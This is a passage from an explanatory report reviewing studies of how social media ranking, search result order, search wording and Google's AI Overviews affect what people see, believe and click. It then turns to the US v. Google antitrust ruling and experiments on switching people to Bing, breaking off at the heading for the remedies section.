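To separate the effect of these follows from the effect of ranking itself, Gauthier and colleagues looked at everyone's chronological feed, even if they did not use it. The share of posts from conservative accounts in that feed was 9 percentage points higher in the group that had switched to ranking than in the group that had not. Ranking could not have put those posts there directly, because the chronological feed showed only accounts that people followed.

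This would take few follows, as an invented example shows. Suppose a woman follows 100 accounts, 15 of them conservative, and the ranked feed leads her to follow 12 conservative activists. When she returns to the chronological feed, 27 of her 112 accounts are conservative. If all the accounts post equally often, the conservative share of the posts she sees has risen from 15 to 24 percent.

The real figure is much less certain, with a confidence interval from 2.6 to 15.5 points. Only 599 people used the extension at the end of the study. If 24 percent of them had started on the chronological feed, as in the full sample, the result comes from about 145 people.

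This also may not count as lock-in, since the experiment does not show whether people kept following the activists because they liked them or only because they never got around to unfollowing them.

### What the Meta experiment could not detect

If Gauthier and colleagues are right, the 2020 experiment could not have shown what ranking does to people who are new to it. Suppose that joining a ranked feed permanently shifts someone's attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations. Years later, researchers randomly switch half of these long-time users to a chronological feed. Both halves still have the 0.12 shift, so the researchers find no difference between them, just as they would if ranking had never influenced anyone.

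The null result still helps answer the narrower question of whether removing ranking for a few months changes the attitudes of people who are used to it. It seems not to, on either Meta's platforms or X. This matters to a regulator who hopes that offering a chronological feed will reverse an earlier effect. But the X experiment does not show that Facebook's ranking ever changed people's attitudes, since the platforms and their users differ.

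The follows also don't fully explain why attitudes stayed the same. On X, people who switched ranking off saw considerably more posts from news outlets, both liberal and conservative, and their attitudes did not change. The mix of content also changed substantially on Facebook. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the content people engage with most may have stayed in their feeds despite these changes. Alternatively, attitudes may persist whatever the feed contains, because someone who has formed an opinion about a war may not reconsider it after seeing different posts.

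Studies in which people leave a platform give some support to the idea that followed accounts matter, since leaving removes those accounts' posts as well as the ranking. Gauthier and colleagues note that people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less politically polarized. In 2020, deactivation reduced reported support for Trump, but the effect did not meet the researchers' own threshold for significance. Quitting also changes how people spend their time, so these studies cannot isolate the effect of followed accounts.

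### Hysteresis or different people?

The two halves of the X experiment involved different kinds of people. Random assignment makes the comparison within each half fair, but the halves themselves were split by which feed people were already using. X showed the ranked feed by default, so users of the chronological feed had to switch to it themselves. They were somewhat older, more likely to have a college degree and more likely to use X for news.

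Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each half to resemble the other in these respects, and the difference between switching on and switching off remained. They could not do this for traits they had not measured. For example, they suggest that people who like to be in control might both avoid ranked feeds and react to them differently. If such people are easier to influence, ranking could affect the 24 percent without ever having affected the 76 percent, which would explain the results without hysteresis.

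The results in the table hint at hysteresis. After seven weeks, people who had switched to ranking gave much the same answers as those who had used it all along, as would be expected if ranking had moved both groups to about the same place and then had little further effect. But the groups differed in other ways, so the similarity could be a coincidence. Costa's *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?*, an article from Gauthier's university, asks what could happen over a few years if seven weeks can shift opinions. If the similarity is not a coincidence, opinions might not shift much further.

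Many of the people who switched ranking on had probably used it before, since it is the default and they must have switched it off at some point. If early exposure had permanent effects, some of these people should already have been affected. X's ranking could have changed since they last used it, or they might have switched it off before following many new accounts, but the experiment does not show which.

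Other weaknesses are less serious. The comparison for switching ranking on involved 1,206 people, about half of whom switched, which was enough to detect the effect but not to measure it precisely. Most evidence that people stayed on their assigned feed is self-reported, with 85 percent saying they did so always or most of the time. Among those who used the extension, 89 percent were on their assigned feed. People who ignored their assignment would usually make the two groups more alike, so they are unlikely to have created the effect. The study ended after about seven weeks, so "persistent" does not mean that anyone still held the same views a year later.

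A better design would start with people who have just joined X and have used neither feed. Researchers would randomly divide them into three groups and follow them for a year. The last two columns show the attitudes each theory predicts, in standard deviations, assuming an effect of 0.12.

| First seven weeks | Rest of the year | Final attitudes if the effect fades | Final attitudes if it persists |
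|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Chronological | 0 | 0 |
| Ranked | Chronological | 0 | 0.12 |
| Ranked | Ranked | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Because people would be assigned at random to give up ranking, differences in personality could not explain the result. A fourth group could give up ranking and also agree to let the researchers unfollow every account they had added during the first seven weeks. If the effect faded in this group but persisted among people who kept their follows, the follows would be responsible. If it persisted in both groups, the attitudes would be lasting without the follows.

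This would take more people than Gauthier and colleagues had. Researchers would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.12, or somewhat fewer if they adjusted for earlier answers. To detect a remaining effect half that size, they would need about 4,400 in each group.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

Switching between whole feeds changes many things at once. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only the position of hostile political posts. They recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024 and had them install a browser extension that intercepted their ranked feeds on X. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic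 practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The software counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them.

After three days without changes, the extension reordered the feeds for a week. For some participants, it moved hostile posts so far down that they saw 91 percent fewer than a control group did. For others, it added hostile posts that agreed with their politics, raising exposure by 23 percent. Each participant rated their feelings towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

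People who saw fewer hostile posts became 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (*Science*, 2025), Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the rise in hostility between American parties. That comparison makes a small change sound large, though the change is notable for a single week. Most participants had not noticed any effect on their feeds, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

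This same outcome did not change in the Meta experiments or in Gauthier and colleagues' study. One likely reason for the difference is that the extension targeted the posts most likely to cause hostility, while a chronological feed removes some such posts and adds others. The timing may also have mattered. In comments published by the Science Media Centre Spain, an expert warned against generalizing from people with politically dense feeds in the most heated phase of an election.

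The result also complicates the case for hysteresis. Participants had already been using X's ranked feed, and showing them fewer hostile posts made them feel warmer towards the other party within a week. Earlier exposure had therefore not fixed those feelings, unlike the issue attitudes that did not change when people left the ranked feed. Anger and sadness changed even more quickly. Participants reported less of both while using the reordered feed, but the surveys after the experiment showed no significant effect on emotions. Piccardi and colleagues did not follow people for longer, so nobody knows how soon the warmer feelings would have faded once the hostile posts came back.

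They also found no significant change in time spent on X or in how often people liked or reposted what they saw. A platform might therefore be able to show fewer hostile posts without losing much engagement, although a drop too small for this study to detect might still matter to a company with hundreds of millions of users.

### The evidence for filter bubbles

In 2011, the activist Eli Pariser popularized the term "filter bubble" for the idea that personalized ranking surrounds people with views they already hold. On Facebook in 2020, like-minded sources supplied 50.4 percent of what the median user saw, while sources from the other side supplied 14.7 percent. But only about a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources.

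Ranking was responsible for only part of this, and much of the rest came from users' own choices of friends, Pages and Groups. In the chronological feed, the like-minded share fell from 53.7 to 48.1 percent, and the share from the other side also fell, from 20.7 to 18.7 percent, so ranking had favoured sources with a clear political leaning on both sides over those in the middle. The companion study of political news found that liberal and conservative audiences overlapped less in what they saw than in what they could have seen, and less still in what they clicked on or shared.

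On X, ranking slightly increased Democrats' exposure to conservative posts, from 5.4 percent of the political posts in their chronological feeds to 9.3 percent in their ranked feeds. Ranking also promoted activists from a user's own side more strongly than those from the other side. A Democrat could therefore see a few more conservative posts while also seeing more from liberal activists, so neither finding alone shows whether she was in a bubble.

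Research has mostly not supported a strong version of the claim that YouTube's recommendations lead viewers towards extreme videos, a worry many people had long before the X experiment. Brown (2024), in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, quotes Manoel Ribeiro, who co-wrote a study of the recommender, as saying that people who followed its suggestions at random would probably watch less radical content than they usually do. This suggests that viewers' own preferences lead them to such videos more than the recommender does.

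In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people to test how recommendations affect attitudes. They built a copy of YouTube's interface so they could control the recommendations. Some participants got more partisan suggestions than others, and everyone could choose what to watch. More partisan recommendations had no detectable polarizing effect. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*.

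Twenty-three minutes is long enough to test whether a few partisan videos can change someone's mind, but not whether months of them can. People also had no time to build up a list of channels and return to it for weeks, so the experiments left little opportunity for the mechanism that Gauthier and colleagues propose. An effect too small to detect in one person could still matter across a whole country, a caution that Paul reports in *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow* from researchers who had found that the problem affected few users.

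### X's ranking after 2023

X has continued to change its system since Gauthier and colleagues studied it. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Celia Díaz Catalán, a researcher at the Complutense University of Madrid, said that the results could be different today because of these changes. But the conservative tilt may persist across versions of the software. An earlier study cited by Gauthier and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content after its introduction in 2016, years before Elon Musk bought the company.

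The two experiments on X cannot be used to measure how the feed changed between them. Political posts made up about 50 percent of the ranked feed in Gauthier and colleagues' 2023 data and 32 percent of what Piccardi and colleagues' participants viewed in 2024. X might have reduced the amount of politics, but the two teams also recruited different people and defined political posts differently. To measure the change, researchers would have had to keep recording the same users' feeds, using the same definitions. They could then have seen when the mix of posts shifted, but without X's records they would still have had to guess whether the company had changed the ranking or people had started posting about something else.

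## Search results and AI summaries: effects on what people learn and decide

People have more influence over what they see in a search engine than in a feed, which chooses posts without a specific request. The words they type determine which pages the engine considers, though the engine decides the order of the results. Google also now answers many searches with an AI-written summary called an AI Overview, usually above the links.

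Search results and AI summaries can each affect what people see and open, what they believe afterwards, and what they then do, such as how they vote or what they buy. A change in one of these may not lead to a change in the next. Experiments have clearly shown changes in what people see and, at least for a short time, in what they believe. There is much less evidence of changes in what they do.

### The order of results

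The psychologist Robert Epstein and his colleague Ronald Robertson tested the effect of search result order in a 2015 paper, which Epstein (2023) later attached to his testimony to a US Senate committee. In each of three experiments in San Diego, 102 people researched Australia's 2010 election between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, which few of them knew anything about. They said whom they would vote for, spent up to 15 minutes on a mock search engine, and then answered again. The engine gave everyone the same 30 web pages, but it listed pages favourable to Gillard first for one group, pages favourable to Abbott first for another, and used an order that favoured neither for a third.

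People opened the higher results more often and spent most of their time on the first page, so the groups read different things. Afterwards, more people preferred the candidate their ranking favoured. Epstein and Robertson measure this shift as "vote manipulation power", the percentage increase in the number of people backing the favoured candidate. In their first experiment, that number rose 48.4 percent, from 31 to 46. But the two groups with biased rankings had 68 members in total, so the favoured candidate's share rose by 22 percentage points. The table gives both measures for all five experiments.

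| Experiment | People shown a biased ranking | Backed the favoured candidate before | After | Vote manipulation power | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, obvious bias | 68 | 31 | 46 | 48.4% | 22 |
| San Diego, lightly disguised | 68 | 30 | 49 | 63.3% | 28 |
| San Diego, better disguised | 68 | 30 | 41 | 36.7% | 16 |
| United States, online | 1,400 | 701 | 961 | 37.1% | 19 |
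| India, during an election | 2,150 | 728 | 805 | 10.6% | 4 |

In the last San Diego experiment, the researchers disguised the bias by moving one result favouring the other candidate up to third place, and none of the participants showed any sign of noticing it. The researchers asked only whether anything about the rankings had "bothered" people, so they probably missed some who did notice. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, found the effect again among 3,600 people in 39 countries.

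### Voters who already know the candidates

The San Diego participants rated their familiarity with the Australian candidates at an average of 1.4 out of 10. Voters in a real election know far more and hear from both campaigns, so a ranking should affect them less. Epstein and Robertson raised this objection and ran their fifth experiment on undecided voters during India's 2014 election to address it. Those voters rated their familiarity with the three main candidates between 7.7 and 8.5, and the effect was much smaller.

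The Indian participants also searched for less than half as long as those in San Diego. That probably does not explain the drop, because the online American sample searched for almost as short a time and still shifted by 37.1 percent. Within that sample, people who knew the candidates better shifted about half as much as those who knew them less well.

Epstein and Robertson also give a higher figure for India, 19.8 percent, which excludes 56 people who moved away from the favoured candidate. They argue that a search engine could avoid showing biased rankings to people who would react against them. But the company would have to identify those people in advance, and some of the 56 probably changed their minds for unrelated reasons. Some of the people who moved towards the favoured candidate must also have had unrelated reasons, yet the calculation includes them.

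The researchers estimate how much rankings could shift an election by multiplying the share of voters who are online, the share of online voters who are undecided, and the vote manipulation power. If 80 percent are online, 10 percent of those are undecided and the power is 25 percent, biased rankings could overturn a lead of 2 percent (0.8 × 0.1 × 0.25). With the power measured in India, the figure is 0.85 percent, or somewhat less because there were three candidates. That would still be enough to overturn a margin like the 0.24 percent in the Australian contest. But the formula assumes that every undecided voter online sees the biased rankings and votes as the participants said they would.

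The researchers could not rule out that the effect wears off within hours. A later paper, *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, reports that repeated exposure to similarly biased content can produce increasingly large shifts. This finding makes a sustained campaign more worrying, but it does not show how long the shift lasts after exposure stops.

### What Google showed its users

These experiments show what a biased ranking could do, but not whether Google's rankings are biased. Robertson later led a study of real searches, *Users choose to engage with more partisan news* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2023), which used a browser extension to track volunteers' browsing around the time of the 2018 and 2020 US elections. According to Scimex's *Are Google Search algorithms creating an online 'echo chamber'*, the extension recorded the links Google showed them, the links they followed,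 and the other sites they visited. The researchers analysed about 102,000 search results from 275 people in 2018 and about 226,000 from 418 people in 2020.

People engaged with more partisan news than Google showed them. Northeastern University, where several of the researchers worked, reported that participants' politics had only a "small and inconsistent relationship" with how many partisan and unreliable sources appeared in their results. Quartz quoted one of the researchers, David Lazer, as saying that Google could plausibly put each user's favourite news sites first, and that this might even make users happier, but that Google did not do it.

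This is good evidence that Google Search was not putting people in personalised filter bubbles at the time. It is weaker evidence about any bias that affected everyone equally, because results slanted the same way for Democrats and Republicans would not depend on the user's politics either. The researchers also scored whole websites instead of individual articles, and Robertson acknowledged that reliability can vary within a publication. They did not test whether the results changed anyone's mind.

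### The words people type

Users influence their results through the search terms they choose. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) report 21 studies with 9,906 participants on search terms that presume an answer. Someone who suspects that coffee is bad for her might search for "caffeine health risks", find mostly risks, and take them as confirmation.

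In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics and wrote a search term for each. Depending on the topic, between 9 and 34 percent of the terms leaned in one direction. That direction correlated weakly with what the person already believed, at between 0.13 and 0.24. In another study, people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. The correlation was higher, at 0.34, although only 8 percent said they had been trying to confirm what they thought. Most people who used one-sided terms therefore seem to have done so unintentionally.

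The researchers then told some people to search Google for "Nuclear energy is good" and others to search for "Nuclear energy is bad". Those who searched for the favourable phrase ended up with more favourable views. The same thing happened on all six topics, with differences ranging from 0.29 standard deviations for crime rates to 1.39 for nuclear energy. To check that the phrases themselves were not responsible, the researchers gave people in another group different phrases about caffeine but showed them all the same results, and their beliefs did not differ.

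These differences are large partly because everyone had to use a one-sided term. When 751 people researched caffeine, half used their own terms and half searched for "caffeine health benefits and risks". Two people who began one point apart on the belief scale ended about 0.64 points apart if they used their own terms, and 0.55 points apart with the balanced one. Only about 0.045 of the 0.64 points came from the direction of their search terms. Most of the gap must have had other causes, such as people giving more weight to results they agreed with or not changing their minds much after a few minutes of reading.

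### What happened when the engine returned broader results

Asking people to correct for their own narrow searches did not work very well. Making a second search did not weaken the link between their earlier and later beliefs. Asking them beforehand how the opposite search term might have changed their views helped more, roughly halving the gap between people who searched for caffeine's benefits and those who searched for its risks.

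Leung and Urminsky had more success when they changed the results. In one experiment, their search engine alternated between results for the user's own term and results for "caffeine health risks and benefits". People who saw the mixture viewed caffeine half a point more favourably than people who saw only results for their own terms, and both groups rated their results as equally useful and relevant. The researchers got a similar result with two chatbots that answered questions about ageing and mental ability. One was instructed to give the most relevant answer and the other to cover several perspectives.

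A company could apparently broaden its results without annoying its users, but the studies measured the direction of people's beliefs, not their accuracy. A balanced list suits a question about caffeine, which has both benefits and risks, much better than a question such as whether the Earth is flat. Somebody at the company would have to decide which questions deserve balance. Leung told Biz New Orleans that her team still needed to find out when broader results "could inadvertently increase exposure to inaccurate content".

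### Searching to check a false story

Inaccurate content can mislead even people who search online to avoid it. Schools and social media companies often advise people to look up a suspicious story. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested that advice in five experiments, reported in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*.

In the first of five experiments, Americans judged popular news articles within 48 hours of publication, and the researchers encouraged a random group to search online before answering. Six professional fact-checkers judged the same articles. People in the search group were 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true, a relative increase of 19 percent. In the other four experiments, the increase was between 6.6 and 10.7 points. One of these used articles that were three to six months old,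 so fact-checkers had had time to respond.

In another study, people judged whether an article was true, searched online, and judged it again. Among those who had correctly called a false article false, 17.6 percent changed their answer to true, while only 5.8 percent of those who had wrongly believed it changed their answer to false.

The likely reason is that false stories often fall into data voids, topics on which a search engine has little reliable material to return. Reputable outlets often ignore a false story, while unreliable ones copy it from each other, so a search finds several sites that seem to confirm it. In the final experiment, Aslett and colleagues recorded people's Google results. Of the people who searched about a false article, 38 percent saw at least one unreliable news site in the top ten results, compared with 15 percent for true articles.

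The wording of the search also mattered. One article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Of the searches that included that phrase, 63 percent returned an unreliable site, while none of those that used "famine" without "engineered" did. More generally, 77 percent of searches that repeated a false article's headline or web address returned an unreliable site, compared with 21 percent of other searches.

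Teaching people not to paste headlines or web addresses into a search engine would solve only part of the problem, because 9 percent of searches contained one. In 1,000 searches, about 69 of the 90 with a pasted headline or address would return an unreliable site, as would about 191 of the 910 without one.

People whose results included a substantial share of unreliable sites became more likely to believe false articles, while people who saw only very reliable sites did not. This is consistent with unreliable results causing the increase in belief but does not prove it, because people who got poor results had chosen different search terms and may have differed in other ways. For example, people with weaker digital skills were more likely to paste the article's headline into the search engine.

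Searching also made people more likely to believe true stories, by 7.2 points in the first experiment and by an uncertain 2.1 points in the second. Whether the advice to search does more good than harm therefore depends on how many of the stories people look up are false. Searching adds more mistakes than it prevents only if more than about 56 percent are false, based on the first experiment's figures, or about 23 percent, based on the second's. Most news that people read is true, but they are more likely to check the stories they doubt.

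Some other experiments found that searching helps. *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?* reports that searching reduced false beliefs on average, even among people with a reason to confirm them. Searching also made people's feelings towards South Korea and ethnic Koreans in Japan more negative. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people found misleading videos less credible after searching. The findings may conflict because some false claims have attracted many more rebuttals than others. A claim's age alone does not explain the conflict, since Aslett and colleagues found much the same effect months after publication.

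### How AI Overviews change clicks

An AI Overview can answer a question before the user chooses a link. Pew Research Center examined the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. Google showed an AI summary in 18 percent of their 68,879 searches, according to Particle.news' *Google AI Overviews Halve Clicks as Google and Pew Disagree on Impact*. Ask Studies' *Google’s AI Overviews are hurting clicks* (2025) reports that 58 percent of the users saw at least one. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8 percent of searches with a summary and 15 percent of those without. They clicked on a source cited in the summary only about 1 percent of the time.

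Google called Pew's method unrepresentative and said that it still sent billions of clicks to websites every day, which could be true even after a large fall. A more serious problem is that Pew compared searches that produced a summary with different searches that did not. Someone who asks for the boiling point of water may get a summary, but might not have clicked on anything without one. PPC Land reports that Google has made this kind of objection to other traffic studies, arguing that they used skewed sets of queries.

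Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided the problem with a randomised experiment. In January 2026, they recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer, and followed them for up to two weeks. For some of them, a browser extension hid every AI Overview and moved the links up to fill the space. More than 95 percent of these users noticed no change or were unsure.

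| | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to other websites per search that triggered an Overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Share of those searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks per search that did not trigger an Overview | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Clicks per search, all searches | 0.52 | 0.64 |

When an Overview appeared, it cut clicks by 38 percent, or 39.8 percent in the researchers' later figures in ProMarket. Across all searches, the reduction was about 19 percent. The table is also relevant to the objection to Pew's comparison. With the Overviews hidden, searches that would have triggered one got 0.61 clicks each, almost as many as those that did not. In this sample, at least, the type of question explains very little of the difference in clicks.

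The loss came almost entirely from Overviews at the very top of the page, where more than 80 percent of them appeared. Overviews lower down made no detectable difference. Agarwal and Sen did not assign the positions at random, so the searches with Overviews lower down may have been of a different kind. Still, the pattern resembles what Epstein and Robertson found for ordinary results.

People searched about as often with Google's AI Overviews as without them and clicked on about as many advertisements, though the estimate for advertisements is imprecise. Google therefore has little commercial reason to remove Overviews, even though they reduced visits to other websites.

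The researchers sent another group to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, for every query. These users clicked on other sites least often, 0.36 times per search, and were less satisfied. So many dropped out or installed software to get around AI Mode that the comparison with the other groups is only suggestive.

Overviews appeared in 42 percent of the searches in this experiment, far more than in Pew's data, but the two samples differ, so this is only a rough sign of growth. UCLA Anderson Review cites an analysis in which about 46 percent of queries of seven or more words triggered an Overview, compared with 9.5 percent of single-word queries, and reports that queries are getting longer. A longer query also leaves more room for an assumption, as in "why is caffeine bad for you", so Overviews may be most common on the searches where the user's wording matters most.

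### What people take from an AI answer

People who click less do not necessarily learn less. Agarwal and Sen asked participants how satisfied they were with Google, how good its information was and how easy it was to find. The answers were practically the same with and without Overviews, and they conclude that Overviews take traffic from publishers without a measurable benefit to users. This is a fair reading of the survey, but Agarwal and Sen did not test what participants learned, and their draft does not yet report how long participants spent on the websites they opened.

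Satisfaction is also a poor guide to accuracy, because someone who gets a wrong answer in confident prose has no reason to complain. Anyone evaluating an AI summary has to check whether its claims are true and whether the cited pages support them. A summary might give the right date for a treaty but cite a page that never mentions the date, so the reader can't verify it from the source.

Readers are unlikely to catch these mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 summary in 20 contains a mistake. Of 10,000 searches with a summary, 500 would then show a mistake. At the rates Pew measured, people would open a cited source in about 5 of those 500 searches and an ordinary result in about 40.

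An experiment from before AI Overviews suggests that reading fewer pages may not change opinions much. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* tested an answer box above search results about an election that favoured one candidate. The box reduced the average number of results people opened from 4.25 to 3.35. Vote manipulation power was 44.1 percent without the box and 48.7 percent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the comparison involved only 421 people, so it could have missed a modest effect.

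The content of an AI answer can change beliefs, at least for a few minutes. Leung and Urminsky showed people answers that ChatGPT had written to one-sided queries about gas prices, crime and nuclear energy. The beliefs of people who saw answers to opposite queries differed by about half a standard deviation, even though the answers acknowledged the other side. The study used GPT-3.5, which is several generations old, and newer models may handle leading questions differently.

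Epstein and Robertson recorded only how participants said they would vote. The clearest evidence about actions comes from a study of a smaller decision. Leung and Urminsky had 346 students in the Netherlands search Google for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, then let them choose an energy drink to take home. Of the students who searched for benefits, 52 percent took the caffeinated version, compared with 36 percent of those who searched for risks. The students chose just after searching and had little to lose, whereas a voter or a patient usually has more time to decide and other people to ask.

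## United States v. Google: whether a lead in search sustains itself

Most Americans get their search results, and now their AI summaries, from Google. In 2020, the US Department of Justice sued the company, arguing that it kept this position partly by paying to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington agreed in August 2024, ruling that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly.

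Mehta credited Google with hiring thousands of skilled engineers and building the best search engine in the industry, and did not think it had got its lead by luck. The case therefore differs from Music Lab, where a song could become a hit in one world and not in another because of who arrived first. The dispute is about whether a company that earned its lead could later keep it without continuing to earn it.

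### The loop in the 2024 ruling

Mehta put Google's share of American searches at about 80 percent in 2009 and nearly 90 percent in 2020, when its share on mobile devices was almost 95 percent. Microsoft's Bing came second overall, with about 6 percent.

He described a loop that starts with default placement. Google pays Apple, Mozilla, phone makers and mobile carriers a share of its advertising revenue to be the default on their products. In 2021, it paid them more than $26 billion, nearly four times its other search-specific costs combined. About half of American searches went through defaults that these contracts covered, and another fifth through copies of Google's Chrome browser that people had downloaded themselves. Google learns from these searches which results people want and uses this to improve its ranking. Better results attract more users and advertisers, and Google uses the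 revenue they bring in to pay for default placement again.

Liebowitz and Margolis expected the owner of a better technology to outbid its rivals for early customers. In search, the company with the most users also has the most advertising revenue to share, so it can usually outbid a newcomer, even one with a better engine.

Defaults matter to some extent. Bing handled about 80 percent of searches on Microsoft's Edge browser, where it is the default. But people who dislike Bing may also avoid Edge, so this figure may exaggerate the effect.

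### What a search engine gains from clicks

A Google system called Navboost uses records of what people clicked for each query over the previous 13 months. Mehta found that Bing would need more than 17 years to collect as much data.

Google's larger supply of data matters more for rare queries than for common ones. If three out of four people who type a certain phrase prefer page B to page A, one person's click identifies the page most people prefer 75 percent of the time. After 15 people have typed the phrase, the page with more clicks is the preferred one about 98 percent of the time. After a thousand, the engine's operators can be practically certain, and another million clicks add almost nothing. At the market shares Mehta gave, Google gets about 15 searches for every one on Bing. Both companies therefore have plenty of data on common queries, but on a rare one Google may have 15 clicks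 and Bing only one.

An analysis presented at the trial covered 3.7 million distinct search phrases. People had typed 93 percent of them only into Google and 4.8 percent only into Bing. Counting distinct phrases makes the gap look larger than most users would notice, because a phrase typed once counts as much as a common one like "weather".

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, used Bing's internal logs to estimate the value of more data. For queries that were new to Bing, the click-through rate, or how often people clicked on a result, rose by the same small amount each time the number of queries doubled. With Google's data, Bing's rate would rise from 23.5 to 24.8 percent. If Google has about 16 times as much data as Bing, that is four doublings, each worth about a third of a percentage point. Allcott and colleagues call this analysis more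 speculative than the rest, and it leaves out other advantages of size, such as spreading the cost of indexing the web over more searches.

Newer software may also need less click data. In his 2025 decision on remedies, Mehta noted that RankEmbed, one of Google's deep-learning models, gave better results than earlier ranking models even though it was trained on a hundredth as much data.

### Why Google's engineers kept ranking rules they could inspect

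A company with this much data could train one large model to do all the ranking. Pandu Nayak, a Google vice president responsible for search, testified in 2023 that this would be risky because it would be very hard to control. Google used older methods to narrow down the pages and applied some of its deep-learning models only to the last 20 or 30 candidates.

Hyung-Jin Kim, a Google engineer, told Justice Department lawyers before the remedies trial that people still designed the vast majority of ranking signals by hand. A signal is a score for one property of a page, such as how well its words match the query. When a handmade signal goes wrong, engineers can find and fix it. Kim thought Bing was harder for Microsoft to repair because it relied more on machine learning.

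Google thus gave up some automation so that its engineers could see and change what the ranking did. The engineers' account also suited Google in court, since it implied that the company's results depended on engineering as well as data. The account describes the ranked links, not AI Overviews, whose sentences engineers cannot trace to handmade signals in the same way.

### Paying people to try Bing

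Allcott and colleagues ran an experiment that changed people's default search engines, since no one can observe how search would have developed without Google's payments. They recruited 2,354 desktop users through Prolific, an online survey panel, and recorded their searches with a browser extension until two months after the first survey. At the start, 96 percent used Google for most of their searches. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a control group or one of three treatments.

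Among people who had to choose a default search engine and got help setting it up, 1.2 percent of Google users chose Bing, while 14 percent of Bing users chose Google.

The researchers offered other participants money, usually $10, to switch search engines for two weeks and then choose which one to keep. Of the Google users offered $10, 58 percent switched to Bing, and a third of those kept it. About 19 of every 100 people who got the offer therefore ended up with Bing, compared with about 1 in 100 of those who only had to choose. Both groups faced the same choice, but many in the paid group had already used Bing for two weeks. Among those who kept it, 66 percent said it was better than they had expected, and 57 percent said they had got used to it.

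In the remaining treatment, people got $10 to change their default for only two days, and nobody reminded them to change it back. 81 percent of the Google users accepted. A week later, Bing handled 66 percent of their searches. Its share slipped to 60 percent by the end of the second week and had fallen to 46 percent when the two months were up. Of those still using Bing at the end, 38 percent said they preferred it, while 42 percent had forgotten to switch back or been too lazy to. Paying people to switch for two days affected their searches for two months, which is hysteresis, although Bing's share was still falling.

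### Habit, inattention, mistaken beliefs and quality

Allcott and colleagues used these results to estimate how much each possible cause contributes to Google's share. The effort of changing a setting has almost no effect. Inattention affects more people, since about 34 percent persistently fail to reconsider their default. But it does little to explain why Google's current users stay, because nearly all of them chose Google again when they had to pay attention. Inattention would matter far more if Bing were the default.

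Mistaken beliefs about Bing matter because many people are nearly indifferent between it and Google. In the researchers' model, the median Chrome user would want $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks, and $2.99 after having tried it. The difference is only 21 cents, but even a $1 payment raised Bing's share among Google users to 31 percent. Some of the 21-cent drop may be habit, because people who use Bing for two weeks also learn their way around it, and the experiment cannot fully separate this from discovering that Bing is good.

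Many people do have a real preference for Google. Even a payment of $25 raised Bing's share to only 74 percent. The researchers then simulated several policies for the American desktop market, where Bing has 11 percent in their model:

| Simulated change | Effect on market share | Effect on consumers, per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| Remove switching costs, inattention and mistaken beliefs | Bing rises to 24% | Gain of $6 |
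| Show a choice screen when people install Chrome | Bing gains 1.3 points | Modest gain |
| Make Bing the default on every browser | Bing gains 39 points | Loss of $73 |
| Make Bing the default, then show a choice screen later | Google loses 15 points | About zero |
| Give Bing Google's click data | Little change | Little change |

Google's best reply to the case is that people use its search engine because it is better. In its appeal, quoted in MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling* (2026), the company argued that it "just prevailed in the marketplace fair and square" and that there was no evidence its customers, meaning companies such as Apple and Mozilla, would have chosen a rival without the contracts. Apple executive Eddy Cue had testified that no price Microsoft could offer would have persuaded Apple to make Bing the default.

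The experiment supports much of this reply. People who had to choose nearly always chose Google, and Google would still have about three-quarters of the market in the simulation that removes all these obstacles. The $6 gain suggests that the lock-in costs searchers very little, although the simulation leaves out the prices advertisers pay and the inventions that stronger competition might bring.

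But unfamiliarity gives Google a share it would not otherwise have, and its defaults keep people from trying anything else. Quality also seems to affect people's choices less than Google's reply implies. For some people who had accepted $10, the researchers reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results. They noticed the results were worse, yet Bing's share fell by only 3.4 points. That fall could be chance, although the true fall might be as large as 9 points. An internal Google experiment that Mehta cited also suggested that the company could make its results significantly worse without losing much revenue. If so, the weakest step in the loop is the one in which better results bring in more users, and defaults do more than click data to sustain Google's lead.

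The study covered only desktop browsers, and Google's share is higher on phones, where switching may take more effort. Three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, another had consulted for Google in litigation, and Bing supplied data.

### What Mehta ordered and what he refused

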